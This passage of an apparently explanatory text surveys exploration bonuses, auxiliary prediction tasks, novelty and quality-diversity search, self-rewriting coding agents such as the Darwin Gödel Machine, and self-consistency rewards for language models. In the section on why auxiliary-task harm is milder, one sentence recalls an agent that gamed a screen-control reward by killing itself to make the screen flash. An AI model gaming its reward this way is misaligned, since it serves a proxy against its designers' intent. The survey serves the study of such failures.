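Hu and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems. Plain GRPO solved 47.1 per cent of the problems on the first attempt (pass@1) and 66.4 per cent in at least one of 16 attempts (pass@16). Adding only the novelty bonus raised these figures to 51.1 and 70.6 per cent, and the full method raised them to 52.0 and 73.2 per cent. On another model with 1.5 billion parameters, the full method gained only 1.0 and 2.6 points.

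The result depends heavily on the weight of the bonus. These are the averages for the first model, with the technique for hard questions switched on throughout:

| Weight $\beta$ | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0 | 65.2 |
| 0.5 | 48.2 | 68.2 |
| 1 | 52.0 | 73.2 |
| 5 | 41.6 | 60.9 |

At a weight of 5, the model did worse than with plain GRPO, even though wrong answers never earned the bonus. A large weight can make an unusual solution worth several times as much as a standard one, which may push the model away from its most reliable methods. The scores in this table come from the same six problem sets as the main result, so if they guided the choice of weight, the reported gain is somewhat too high. The novelty bonus added about 200 seconds of computation to every training step.

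Pass@16 also depended on how novelty was defined. It was 67.9 with a bonus for answers to which the model assigned low probability (a measure close to CDE's perplexity), 68.2 with a bonus for new four-word sequences, and 73.2 with the comparison of meanings. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model can produce new word sequences by paraphrasing a solution it already has. Requiring a correct answer rules out most nonsense, but the check covers only the final answer, so incoherent reasoning that happens to end in the right number could still earn the bonus.

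## Auxiliary prediction tasks

Some of the curiosity methods in the previous section turn prediction errors into reward. With an auxiliary task, the errors only adjust the agent's network, and the reward stays as the designer wrote it.

An agent that plays from a screen has to learn which features of the picture matter and how to act on them, and reward is a weak signal for learning the features. The reward at each step is a single number, usually zero, so the network learns nothing from many steps, even when the screen shows doors, walls and apples. If the network also has to predict the next screen, a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels gives it 21,168 numbers to predict at every step, whether or not the agent succeeds.

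### One network, two losses

In a typical agent, an encoder with parameters $\phi$ turns the screen into a shorter list of numbers, called the representation. A policy head with parameters $\theta$ turns this list into action probabilities. The designer attaches another head, with parameters $\psi$, which makes a prediction from the same list. Training minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{RL}}(\phi,\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{aux}}(\phi,\psi).$$

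Only the encoder affects both loss terms. Each training step moves its parameters against the gradient $\nabla_\phi L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda \nabla_\phi L_{\text{aux}}$, and moves the policy head's parameters against the gradient of $L_{\text{RL}}$ alone. The prediction head is not used to choose actions, and in the simplest designs it can be discarded after training.

When the reward loss and the prediction loss push an encoder parameter in opposite directions, the weight $\lambda$ on the prediction loss determines which way it moves. Suppose that for one parameter the gradient is 0.2 from the reward and −3 from the prediction task. With $\lambda = 0.01$ the weighted sum is 0.17, so the parameter moves in the direction that helps with the reward. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the sum is −0.1, so the parameter moves the other way. When the reward gives no gradient, the prediction task sets the direction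 however small $\lambda$ is.

### UNREAL

In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016), Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues added three tasks to A3C, a policy-gradient algorithm that runs many copies of an agent in parallel. They called the result UNREAL.

- Pixel control: the algorithm divides the middle of the screen into a grid of 20 by 20 cells and learns, for each cell, which actions would change its pixels most over time. The agent never follows these 400 extra policies.
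- Reward prediction: the network sees three consecutive frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero.
- Value replay: the network gets extra practice at estimating future reward, using stored recent experience.

The combined loss is

$$L_{\text{UNREAL}} = L_{\text{A3C}} + \lambda_{\text{VR}} L_{\text{VR}} + \lambda_{\text{PC}} \sum_c L_Q^{(c)} + \lambda_{\text{RP}} L_{\text{RP}},$$

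where $c$ runs over the cells of the grid. The weights on value replay and reward prediction were 1. The weight on pixel control varied between runs, from 0.01 to 0.1 in three-dimensional mazes and from 0.0001 to 0.01 in Atari games, where the typical size of pixel changes differs from game to game.

For reward prediction, half the training examples come from moments just before a reward, however rare rewards are in the game. An agent that estimated its future reward from such a sample would be far too optimistic. The reward predictor can safely train on this sample because the predictor is used only to shape the agent's features.

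On 13 levels of Labyrinth, a set of first-person mazes and shooting games, UNREAL averaged 87 per cent of an expert human's score, compared with 54 per cent for A3C. The medians were 92 and 45 per cent. UNREAL also matched A3C's best performance in about a tenth as many game steps. Computation fell by less, because UNREAL also trains on stored experience between steps. Both averages come from the best three runs among many with different settings. UNREAL had one more setting to vary, but selection doesn't explain the gain, because UNREAL also did better across the whole range of settings.

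Two of the three tasks make fuller use of the designer's own reward. Only pixel control is based on a correlate, and the choice of correlate mattered. On three maze levels, Jaderberg and colleagues also tried adding a more obvious task to A3C, reconstructing the screen. The agent learned faster at first but ended with lower scores than plain A3C, even with settings retuned for each method. Predicting how the pixels would change worked better than reconstruction, and learning to control the changes worked best. The researchers suspect that reconstruction made the network concentrate on irrelevant scenery, since objects that give rewards are rarely in view.

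### Features learned without reward

Reconstruction did much better in Dreamer, a family of agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3. Its encoder compresses each screen into a representation, and a sequence model predicts the next representation from the earlier ones and the actions. Other parts of the world model reconstruct the screen, predict the reward and predict whether the game will continue. The policy then trains on sequences of about 15 steps that the world model predicts without generating images.

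Hafner and colleagues tested which signal DreamerV3's features depend on by training it on 14 tasks while blocking some of the gradients to the representation. One version blocked the gradients from reconstruction, and the other blocked those from predicting reward and value. The policy still learned from reward in both versions, so only the source of the features changed. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the version of the paper published in *Nature* in 2025, reports that performance depended mostly on reconstruction, and that the reward and value gradients helped further on some tasks.

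*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) reports a similar test of DreamerV2, an earlier agent in the family, on 55 Atari games. In *Dreamer-CDP*, Hauri and Zenke (2026) describe a later agent that, instead of reconstructing the screen, predicts the features that the encoder will extract from the next one. They tested it in Crafter, the game similar to Minecraft.

| Agent and measure | Complete agent | No image or feature prediction | No reward gradients in the features |
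|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2, average fraction of the human world record (capped at 1) | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Dreamer-CDP, Crafter score (per cent) | 16.2 | 3.2 | 12.7 |

In both cases, features learned from prediction without reward were almost as good as features learned from prediction and reward together, while features learned without the main prediction task were nearly useless. Without the reward gradients, DreamerV2 did better on 15 games, did worse on 22, and tied on the rest. Its developers suggest that features not specific to past rewards may transfer better to new situations.

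In Crafter, the agent that predicted features scored about as well as the original DreamerV3, which reconstructs pixels and scored 14.5 per cent. But the Crafter score gives extra weight to rare achievements, and the original agent earned more total reward, 11.7 against 9.8.

Prediction also helps agents that can't store their experience. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) describes a small agent that uses each observation once and then discards it. With the added task of predicting its own future features, the agent outperformed the best earlier agents of this type in Atari and two sets of simpler games.

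Each of these tests removes a part from an agent designed around that part, so they don't show that reward can't train good features. *HarmonyDream: Task Harmonization inside World Models* (2024) found that Dreamer learned from much less data with a higher weight on reward prediction, because the image loss had been dominating the world model. A 64-by-64 colour image contributes 12,288 errors to the total and the reward contributes one, so the image has far more influence when the two are weighted equally.

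### Accurate models that control badly

A network with limited capacity reduces its prediction error most by predicting large, regular features accurately. Suppose a game shows a white ball one pixel wide on a dark background in a 64-by-64 image, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Leaving out the ball adds $1/4096$, or about 0.00024, to the mean squared error. Getting the brightness of the whole background wrong by 0.02 adds 0.0004. The small background error therefore increases the loss more than the missing ball does, even though a player could ignore the background entirely.

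Video Pinball was one of the few games in which DreamerV2 did worse than its rivals, and its developers suspected this problem was the cause because the ball occupies a single pixel. The problem isn't inevitable, since DreamerV3 also reconstructs the screen and scored 940,631 in the same game, compared with 775,304 for MuZero, which doesn't predict images.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the general problem its name. In the systems they studied, a model learns to make the observed next states as probable as possible,

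$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i),$$

and a controller then picks the actions with the highest reward according to the model. Nothing in the first objective refers to reward. They compared prediction accuracy with reward for 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. On data from expert performances, the more accurate models tended to earn more. The relationship weakened as the test data covered more of the possible states, and on data from the full range it had no clear trend. Accuracy also kept improving during training after the reward had peaked. In the cart task, the reward fell while the error on held-out data was still going down.

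They also showed that a small change to a model can greatly lower the reward without lowering the model's accuracy. They started with a cart model with which the controller earned a reward of 176, and searched for such a change in the last layer, which holds about 1 per cent of the model's parameters. With the altered model, the controller earned 98, although the model was slightly more accurate than the original. Along an expert's path, the controller planned similar actions with both models except around one time step, where the small change to the model had a large effect on the outcome. The search shows that such models exist but not that ordinary training often produces them. However, the comparison across thousands of ordinary models suggests that the mismatch also matters in practice.

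They proposed giving more weight to accuracy near the path an expert would take. The cart learned from fewer examples this way, but models trained too close to that path failed when the controller strayed from it. The method also requires knowing a good path in advance, which is usually what the agent is supposed to find.

### Models that only preserve values

A more radical answer is to stop asking the model to predict states. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the calculation that a planner performs with a model. Given a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that says how much each state is worth, the planner computes

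$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; s' \sim p}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\big].$$

A model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, if this calculation gives the same result with the model as with the environment for every policy and function in the set. Training minimizes the difference between the two results.

Suppose a button leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability, and both rooms are worth 10. A model that always predicts the red room is wrong half the time about where the agent will end up, but it values the button correctly at 10 (ignoring discounting). It can therefore leave out the blue room and use the capacity for something else. If a new task makes the blue room worthless, the correct value falls to 5, but the model still gives 10. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that as the set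 of policies and functions on which a model must match the environment grows, fewer models qualify, until only a perfect model of the environment is left. They also prove that training a limited model to predict states may miss a solution that preserves the chosen values exactly.

Grimm and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same randomly collected data, then tested the resulting policies in the real environment. The value-equivalent models did better in two grid worlds and in the cart task, especially when the models had little capacity. Some tests used the true values of random policies, which a normal learner wouldn't know. But the value-equivalent models still did better when the tests used functions the agent could represent itself, so this extra information doesn't explain the advantage.

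The best-known large system of this kind is MuZero, which plans with a model trained to predict rewards, values and its own choice of moves. After 200 million steps of Atari, its median score was 693 per cent of a human player's, and DreamerV3's was 830 per cent, though MuZero scored about twice as much as DreamerV3 in Breakout. The two agents differ in many ways besides the loss, including MuZero's use of tree search, so the result mainly shows that both approaches can work at scale.

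Training for value equivalence doesn't guarantee a value-equivalent model. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that the errors in MuZero's predicted values grow quickly with the number of steps predicted, even for its own policy, and that the model predicts poorly for unfamiliar policies. The study suggests that losses with more to predict may generalize better when data are scarce. Hauri and Zenke tested MuDreamer, a version of Dreamer that learns from values and actions instead of images, in Crafter, where rewards are rare. It scored only 7.3 per cent, which they attribute to how little information actions provide in that game. Values also provide little information early in training, because the agent's value estimates are roughly the same everywhere until it finds a reward. A model that treats all screens as identical would preserve those estimates.

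*VPFlow* (2026) reports a contrary result. It compares two versions of a planner that learns to reach goals from recorded data, one trained to predict values and the other to predict its own next representation. The second version had prediction errors between ten and a hundred million times smaller, but it performed no better on any of the four datasets. Its success rate was 28.0 per cent against 78.4 on one dataset and zero against 79.2 on another. On the latter, the encoder had collapsed, meaning its representations were easy to predict because they contained almost no information. Methods for preventing collapse are standard in this kind of training, and Dreamer-CDP includes one, but this planner had none. The comparison therefore clearly shows that a planner can predict accurately and still fail to reach its goals, but it is weak evidence that predicting values is better than a well-designed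 alternative.

Predicting values seems to work better when the model is small and the task is fixed, while predicting images or features seems to work better when rewards are rare. Designers can also combine these approaches. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) trains one network to predict the next observation, its own later features and short-term value, with a separate weight for each.

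### Why the harm is usually milder

In the previous section, an agent rewarded for control over the screen learned to kill itself because its death made the screen flash. UNREAL's network also learns which actions change the most pixels, but its policy isn't rewarded for changing them. A badly chosen auxiliary task can leave the agent with poor features and a low score, but it doesn't usually train the agent to pursue the task itself. If the network is large enough for both tasks, it can still represent the best policy for the reward.

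The harm comes mostly from the limits of the network and training. Reconstruction lowered A3C's final scores in the mazes, probably by using capacity on scenery. Gradients can also conflict, as in the example with a weight of 0.1. The small agent that discards its observations needed a special update rule to keep the prediction task from interfering with the policy. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* places an extra layer between the shared features and one of the prediction tasks, so that the task constrains the features less. A large weight on an auxiliary task may also affect what the agent seeks. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a thesis, warns that too much pixel control could fill the representation with whatever flickers most and indirectly draw the agent towards random-looking states.

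Agents that train inside a world model are less protected from an auxiliary loss that distorts their representation. Dreamer's policy learns from imagined sequences whose rewards the model predicts. If the representation omits something that affects the real reward, the policy maximizes an inaccurate prediction, much as the foraging bird did when its model predicted worms where there were none. The auxiliary loss can then have the same effect as a changed reward. The agent keeps collecting real experience, which can correct the model, but only if the model has enough capacity to represent what it left out.

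## Searching for novelty and keeping an archive

Bonuses and auxiliary losses change what one agent learns. A designer can also pursue a goal indirectly by changing which of many candidates a search keeps. Evolutionary algorithms make small random changes to the survivors of each batch. They usually select for a high score, or fitness, but on some problems they reach a higher score by selecting for something else.

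### Deception

Suppose a robot has to drive out of a maze, and the search scores each robot by how close it is to the exit when time runs out. The exit is just behind a wall to the north, but the only way round the wall starts by heading south. A robot that drives straight at the wall finishes 1 metre from the exit, while one that gets halfway along the correct route finishes 12 metres away. The search therefore discards the second robot and breeds from the first. Small changes to the robot at the wall only take it further from the exit, so the search stops making progress.

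Researchers call a measure deceptive when the path to a better result passes through candidates that score worse. Deception differs from sparse reward because the search gets a precise score for every robot, but following the score leads to a dead end. The distance left to drive would be a better measure, but the designer would already have to know the way through the maze to calculate it. The mediocre answers that Shang and colleagues studied trap a language model in a similar way, since moving towards them raises the reward at first.

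### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, took the score out of the search altogether. In their algorithm, novelty search, the designer chooses a behaviour description $b(x)$, a list of numbers that records what candidate $x$ did. For the maze robots, it was the place where the robot ended up. A candidate's novelty is its average distance from the candidates that behaved most like it:

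$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \operatorname{dist}\big(b(x),\, b(\mu_i)\big).$$

Here $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the $k$ nearest neighbours of $x$, taken from the current population and an archive of earlier candidates. With $k=3$, a robot that stops 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres from its nearest neighbours has a novelty of 0.2, while one that stops 4, 5 and 6 metres from its nearest neighbours has a novelty of 5.

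In each round, the algorithm runs every candidate, calculates its novelty, adds those that are novel enough to the archive, and breeds from the most novel. It stops when a robot happens to reach the exit. Without the archive, the population could drift back to a place it had left, and the algorithm would count that place as new. Unlike a curiosity bonus, novelty search compares whole runs by different candidates.

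Robots that hit the nearest wall soon have many neighbours, so they lose their novelty. Later robots have to travel further to be novel, which means steering through gaps and along corridors. Selecting for novelty can therefore build driving skill without rewarding it directly.

Lehman and Stanley used the same method to evolve the robots' neural networks for either novelty or fitness, which they defined as closeness to the exit. In a maze of medium difficulty, both searches succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed about a third as many robots. In a harder maze with deceptive dead ends, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and fitness search in 3.

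### Which differences count

This success depended on the description. An enclosed maze has a limited number of places to stop, and the exit is one of them, so a search that keeps reaching new places has a good chance of finding it. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could keep reaching new places by wandering off in any direction. Novelty search then succeeded in only a few runs, not significantly more than the fitness search.

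Cuccu and Gomez (2011), in *When Novelty Is Not Enough*, tested novelty search on a task with a much larger space of possible solutions, in which a simulated bulldozer pushes blocks to the edges of a grid. Selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for fitness, but adding novelty to a fitness-based search helped by maintaining variety.

The number of possible behaviours grows very quickly as the description gets longer. If the designer divides each number in the description into 10 ranges, two numbers give 100 kinds of behaviour and ten give 10 billion. A search that tests 250,000 candidates could find at most 0.0025 per cent of those 10 billion kinds.

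A short description can also be useless. A robot described only by the average speed of each wheel could keep finding new ways to spin near the start. Position works better because the task is to reach a particular place. The designer therefore still uses the goal, but only to decide which differences matter. This provides much less information than a score would, because it doesn't indicate where the exit is.

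### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity algorithms use both the score and the description. In MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in *Illuminating Search Spaces by Mapping Elites* (2015), the designer divides the space of descriptions into cells. The archive holds at most one candidate per cell. At every step, the algorithm picks a stored candidate at random, changes it slightly, tests the result and finds its cell. The new candidate enters the archive if the cell is empty or it scores higher than the candidate already there.

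Suppose the candidates are walking robots, the score is speed and each cell in the archive is for a different number of legs. A slow six-legged robot stays in the archive as long as it is the fastest with six legs, even if four-legged robots are much faster. If removing two of its legs produces a robot faster than the archive's four-legged one, the new robot replaces it. An ordinary search would probably have discarded the slow six-legged parent.

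*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) compares MAP-Elites, which keeps this kind of archive, with an evolutionary algorithm that keeps only the highest scorers. The first of its two problems is to choose a limited number of items with overlapping benefits, such as locations for sensors whose coverage may overlap. The second is to choose the cheapest set of items that meets a list of requirements. The paper proves that on both problems MAP-Elites reaches essentially the best guarantee possible for an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, while the other algorithm needs exponential time on some instances.

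With the sensors, the archive can keep the best set of each size. Adding the right sensor to a good set of three gives a good set of four, and so on up to the limit. A search that keeps only the highest scorers may discard the smaller sets, which score worse but can lead to a better answer, as in the maze. It may then be left with complete sets that it can't improve without swapping several sensors at once. The proof applies to cells that match the way good solutions are built, so it doesn't show that every kind of diversity helps.

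### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Researchers have since used archives to improve coding agents. A coding agent consists of a language model and a program that gives it instructions and tools, such as a file editor. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) leave the model unchanged and have the agent rewrite the program. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical system that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes.

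1. The system picks a parent from the archive, which at first contains a single simple agent.
2. Another language model reads the logs of the parent's failures and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes that improvement into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on coding tasks. If the child can still edit code, it enters the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

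About half the children passed the last step on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that the procedure for proposing improvements is fixed and designed for coding benchmarks, which limits what the system can do in other fields.

The chance of picking agent $i$ as a parent is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

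where $\alpha_i$ is the share of tasks it solves and $n_i$ is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent that solves 50 per cent of the tasks and has four such children gets a weight of $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. One that solves 30 per cent and has no children gets 0.119, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a novelty bonus, but it measures only how often the system has already built on an agent. Nothing in the formula compares what the agents do.

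After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks used, compared with 20.0 per cent for the starting agent. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent. Those 50 tasks had also guided the search, so the full benchmark is a fairer test. The score there rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system:

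| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always builds on the highest scorer | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| The starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The version without an archive made almost no progress, but it has to continue from its latest agent even after a bad change, so it isn't an ordinary search for high scores. The version that always builds on the highest scorer is a better comparison, and it closes more than 60 per cent of the gap on both benchmarks. Most of the archive's benefit therefore seems to come from being able to return to a good agent. Building on weaker agents as well adds another 10.3 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot. The Polyglot gain is unlikely to come from a lucky run of the complete system, whose three runs averaged 40.7 per cent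 with a standard deviation of 2.3.

The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent also fits the idea of deception. At rounds 4 and 56, an agent on that line scored lower than its parent, yet its descendants went on to beat every earlier agent. However, a lower score may not always mean a worse agent. If an agent solves 40 per cent of tasks on average, its score on a sample of 60 will typically vary by about 6 percentage points by chance.

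### An agent's score and its descendants' scores

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher coding score will also be better at improving itself, since rewriting its own program is a coding task. But the search needs parents that produce good descendants, and the score is only a correlate of that ability. Wang and colleagues' *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026) shows that the two often diverge. The benchmark-based guidance used by the Darwin machine and another earlier system had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.44 with long-term self-improvement.

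The Huxley machine judges an agent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, set out the formula. Let $n_s^C$ and $n_f^C$ be the numbers of tasks that the members of the clade have solved and failed. For each possible parent, the system draws a random value from

$$\text{Beta}\big(\kappa(1+n_s^C),\;\kappa(1+n_f^C)\big)$$

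and builds on the agent with the highest value. The draws vary more for a clade with few tests, so an agent with an uncertain future still gets a chance. A larger $\kappa$ makes the draws vary less.

Suppose agent A solved 6 of 10 tasks and its two children solved 3 of 10 each, while agent B solved 4 of 10 and its two children solved 7 of 10 each. A has the higher individual score, but its clade solved 12 of 30 tasks and B's solved 18 of 30, so the Huxley machine will usually choose B. The drawback is that the machine has to create and test descendants before it can make this comparison, because a new agent's clade record is just its own score.

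This measure had correlations of 0.63 and 0.78 with long-term self-improvement on the two benchmarks. It has a natural advantage because both quantities come from descendants' results. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley machine's best agent reached 56.7 per cent, while the two earlier systems reached 50.0 and 53.3 per cent. The Huxley machine led by only two to four tasks, but it also needed less than half the computing time. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) notes that the 56.7 per cent came from a different language model than the Darwin machine's original 50.0 per cent, so those two figures are not comparable.

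*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) lists results on all 225 Polyglot tasks with one language model. The starting agent scored 20.0 per cent, the Darwin machine's best agent 27.1 and the Huxley machine's 30.5. The paper's system, SIFT, uses a language model to compare the code of pairs of agents, then chooses parents using both these judgements and test scores. It scored 31.1 or 32.0 per cent, depending on the judge.

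They also found that a score from the search can be misleading about the agent itself. On TerminalBench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line, they retested three agents on the full benchmark:

| Agent | Solved during the search (of 50) | Full benchmark, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14 | 29.2% |
| Highest score in the search | 19 | 28.1% |
| Judge's first choice | 18 | 36.7% |

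The highest scorer's main addition was a tool for checking its own work, but the tool was switched off by default. Its new command line was described as keeping its settings between commands, but it lost them. The judge noticed both faults in the code, though neither showed up in the test score. Fu and colleagues ran only one search with this judge, but picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to reward luck.

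### How much diversity contributes

An archive can help by preserving different ideas, letting the search undo mistakes, or allowing more attempts. Final scores don't separate these effects, so *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines the complete records of 121 searches. In these searches, four systems used language models to evolve programs for 16 problems in mathematics and competitive programming. Each search ran for 100 rounds.

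Much of the apparent variety was repetition. In a typical search, about 30 per cent of the lines added to a program were identical to lines deleted earlier in its ancestry, and this share grew over time in 118 of the 121 searches. Most attempts were also not ancestors of the best program, which was typically only four steps from the starting program in competitive programming and six in mathematics.

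The most common changes adjusted numbers, such as a step size or a limit. Changes to a program's structure were rarer but more likely to raise the score. To see how much of the searches' gains number adjustments could explain, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of the mathematics searches and tuned only their numbers, using a standard optimization method and 24 tests for each program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program equalled or beat the best one the full search had found. In one geometry problem, the search had finished at 0.521, while the tuned program scored 0.886.

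On these problems, then, a method using less compute could have done most of the work of the later rounds. The early rounds may still have needed variety, since by the end of them the search had found the structure that the tuned programs used. The study didn't include reruns of the searches without their archives, so its results can't be used to measure how much diversity contributed.

The Mendel machine provides a more direct test, because one of its operations uses the differences between lineages. When two agents from separate lineages have tried the same task and one has failed, the system shows that agent the records of both attempts, and the agent then changes its own code. A second new operation compares one agent's attempts at different tasks. With both operations, the score on about 60 Polyglot tasks rose from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent. Without the comparison between lineages, it reached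 only 74.6 per cent.

That drop of 18.6 points is weaker evidence for diversity than it looks, because the Huxley machine, which has neither operation, reached 77.9 under the same budget. A system with the remaining new operation should do at least as well as one with neither, unless that operation does harm on its own. The lower score suggests that results vary by at least a few points between runs, and the researchers acknowledge that they could do only a few. The drop is still large enough that the comparison probably helps. In this system, a varied archive provides information about why an agent failed, as well as possible parents.

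*DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) merges lineages directly. It keeps agents that do worse overall, in case one of them contains the only change that solves a particular task. It accepts a merged agent only if that agent solves every task that any of its parents solved. Two agents count as usefully different when they succeed on different tasks, so the designer's goal determines which differences matter, as it did in the maze.

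### Aiming at one hard goal

All these methods give the search something to follow besides the final goal. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, found a case where agents did better with only the final goal. They trained simulated robot arms to put a block in a bin, a lid on a box or a peg in a hole, and a simulated point to move through a spiral maze. Each agent received one example of the finished state and no rewards.

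Random actions never solved these tasks in 600,000 attempts at each robot task or 400,000 at the maze. Agents that always tried for the final goal first succeeded after an average of 3,197 attempts with the box and 15,895 with the peg. Before succeeding, they learned to move the arm, then push the object, then pick it up. They ended with higher success rates than agents that also practised on easier goals chosen by people.

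The method, contrastive reinforcement learning, learns two lists of numbers. One, $\phi(s,a)$, represents taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the other, $\psi(s')$, represents a state that the agent might reach later. Training makes the product $\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(s')$ large when $s'$ came later in the agent's experience and small for mismatched pairs. To reach a goal $g$, the agent favours actions for which $\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(g)$ is large.

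Other algorithms mostly failed with the same single goal. Soft actor-critic, a standard method, rarely or never reached it, whether the agent got a reward only at the goal or for getting closer to it. A method that invents its own intermediate goals had some success, but only in the maze. Contrastive learning stopped working well when one network estimated the value of a state, action and goal together, instead of multiplying two separate lists of numbers.

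Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, explain why the lists matter. Under an assumption about what training achieves, they prove that the agent acts as if it received the reward

$$\psi(s)^\top\psi(g)$$

in every state $s$ it visits. In other words, it seeks states that resemble the goal in its own representation. At the start, almost every state has a similar representation, so everywhere looks like the goal. Training then has to tell the visited states apart. The part of the representation that they all share with the goal is no use for this, so it shrinks. Visited places stop resembling the goal while unvisited ones still do, and the agent moves on. Once it reaches the real goal, the states along the successful route come to resemble the goal, and the agent returns to them.

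The designer specifies only the final goal, but the learning algorithm creates an indirect reward that at first works much like a novelty bonus. Soft actor-critic with a reward only at the goal has no comparable signal until it first succeeds. Bastankhah and colleagues also showed that the effect doesn't require a neural network, since it appeared when they stored a short list of numbers for each state in a table. When they instead stored a separate similarity score for every pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience.

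The result covers only tasks in which the designer can show the agent the state to reach. Even then, the agent may not explore. In one maze with an impossible goal, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach's agent headed towards the goal, got stuck and saw few other places. In the simplified version, the agent did keep moving from room to room when given an imaginary goal.

The agent also isn't strictly following the real goal. Bastankhah and colleagues changed the representation of one patch of floor in a four-room maze to match the goal's. The agent was strongly drawn to the patch and often detoured through it even when it went on to reach the real goal.

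## Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

The robot arms that learned from a single goal still needed an example of the finished state. Language models can improve without being given any answers. Researchers give the model only a list of questions and compute the reward from its own outputs.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on labels chosen by a vote among its own answers. The model writes 64 answers to a question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Training then uses 32 of those answers, giving each a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The method is called test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the same questions it will be tested on.

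Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, reward confidence instead. Before writing each fragment of text, a language model gives every possible fragment $v$ a probability $p_t(v)$. For an answer of $T$ fragments, their reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v),$$

which is the negative of the average entropy. A step at which two fragments are equally likely contributes −0.69 to the sum, and one at which the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 contributes −0.06. A similar reward, self-certainty, measures how far the probabilities are from being equal for all fragments. Both do the opposite of the curiosity bonuses for text, which pay a model for writing what it considers unlikely.

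### The gains and the puzzle

Zuo and colleagues tested the vote on several sets of questions, including AIME 2024 (30 hard competition problems) and MATH-500 (500 easier ones). The score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba trained on extra mathematics, rose from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent on MATH-500. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B rose from 48.6 to 63.7 per cent on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Qwen model got slightly worse.

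Some of the improvement probably came from shorter answers rather than better mathematics. Before training, a smaller Qwen model solved 25.9 per cent of the easiest MATH-500 problems, fewer than it solved at medium difficulty. Its answers to these easy problems averaged about 2,300 tokens (fragments of text), with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged about 620 tokens, and the model solved 71.2 per cent. It seems the model could often solve these problems before training but wrote so much that it reached the limit before finishing.

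The rest is harder to explain, because on a single question the vote can't tell the model anything it didn't already believe. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what the reward does there. If the majority answer has probability $p$, the ideal update changes this to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. With $e^{1/\beta} = 2$, a probability of 0.4 becomes 0.57, then 0.73, and eventually approaches 1, whether or not the answer is right. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. He and colleagues call this sharpening.

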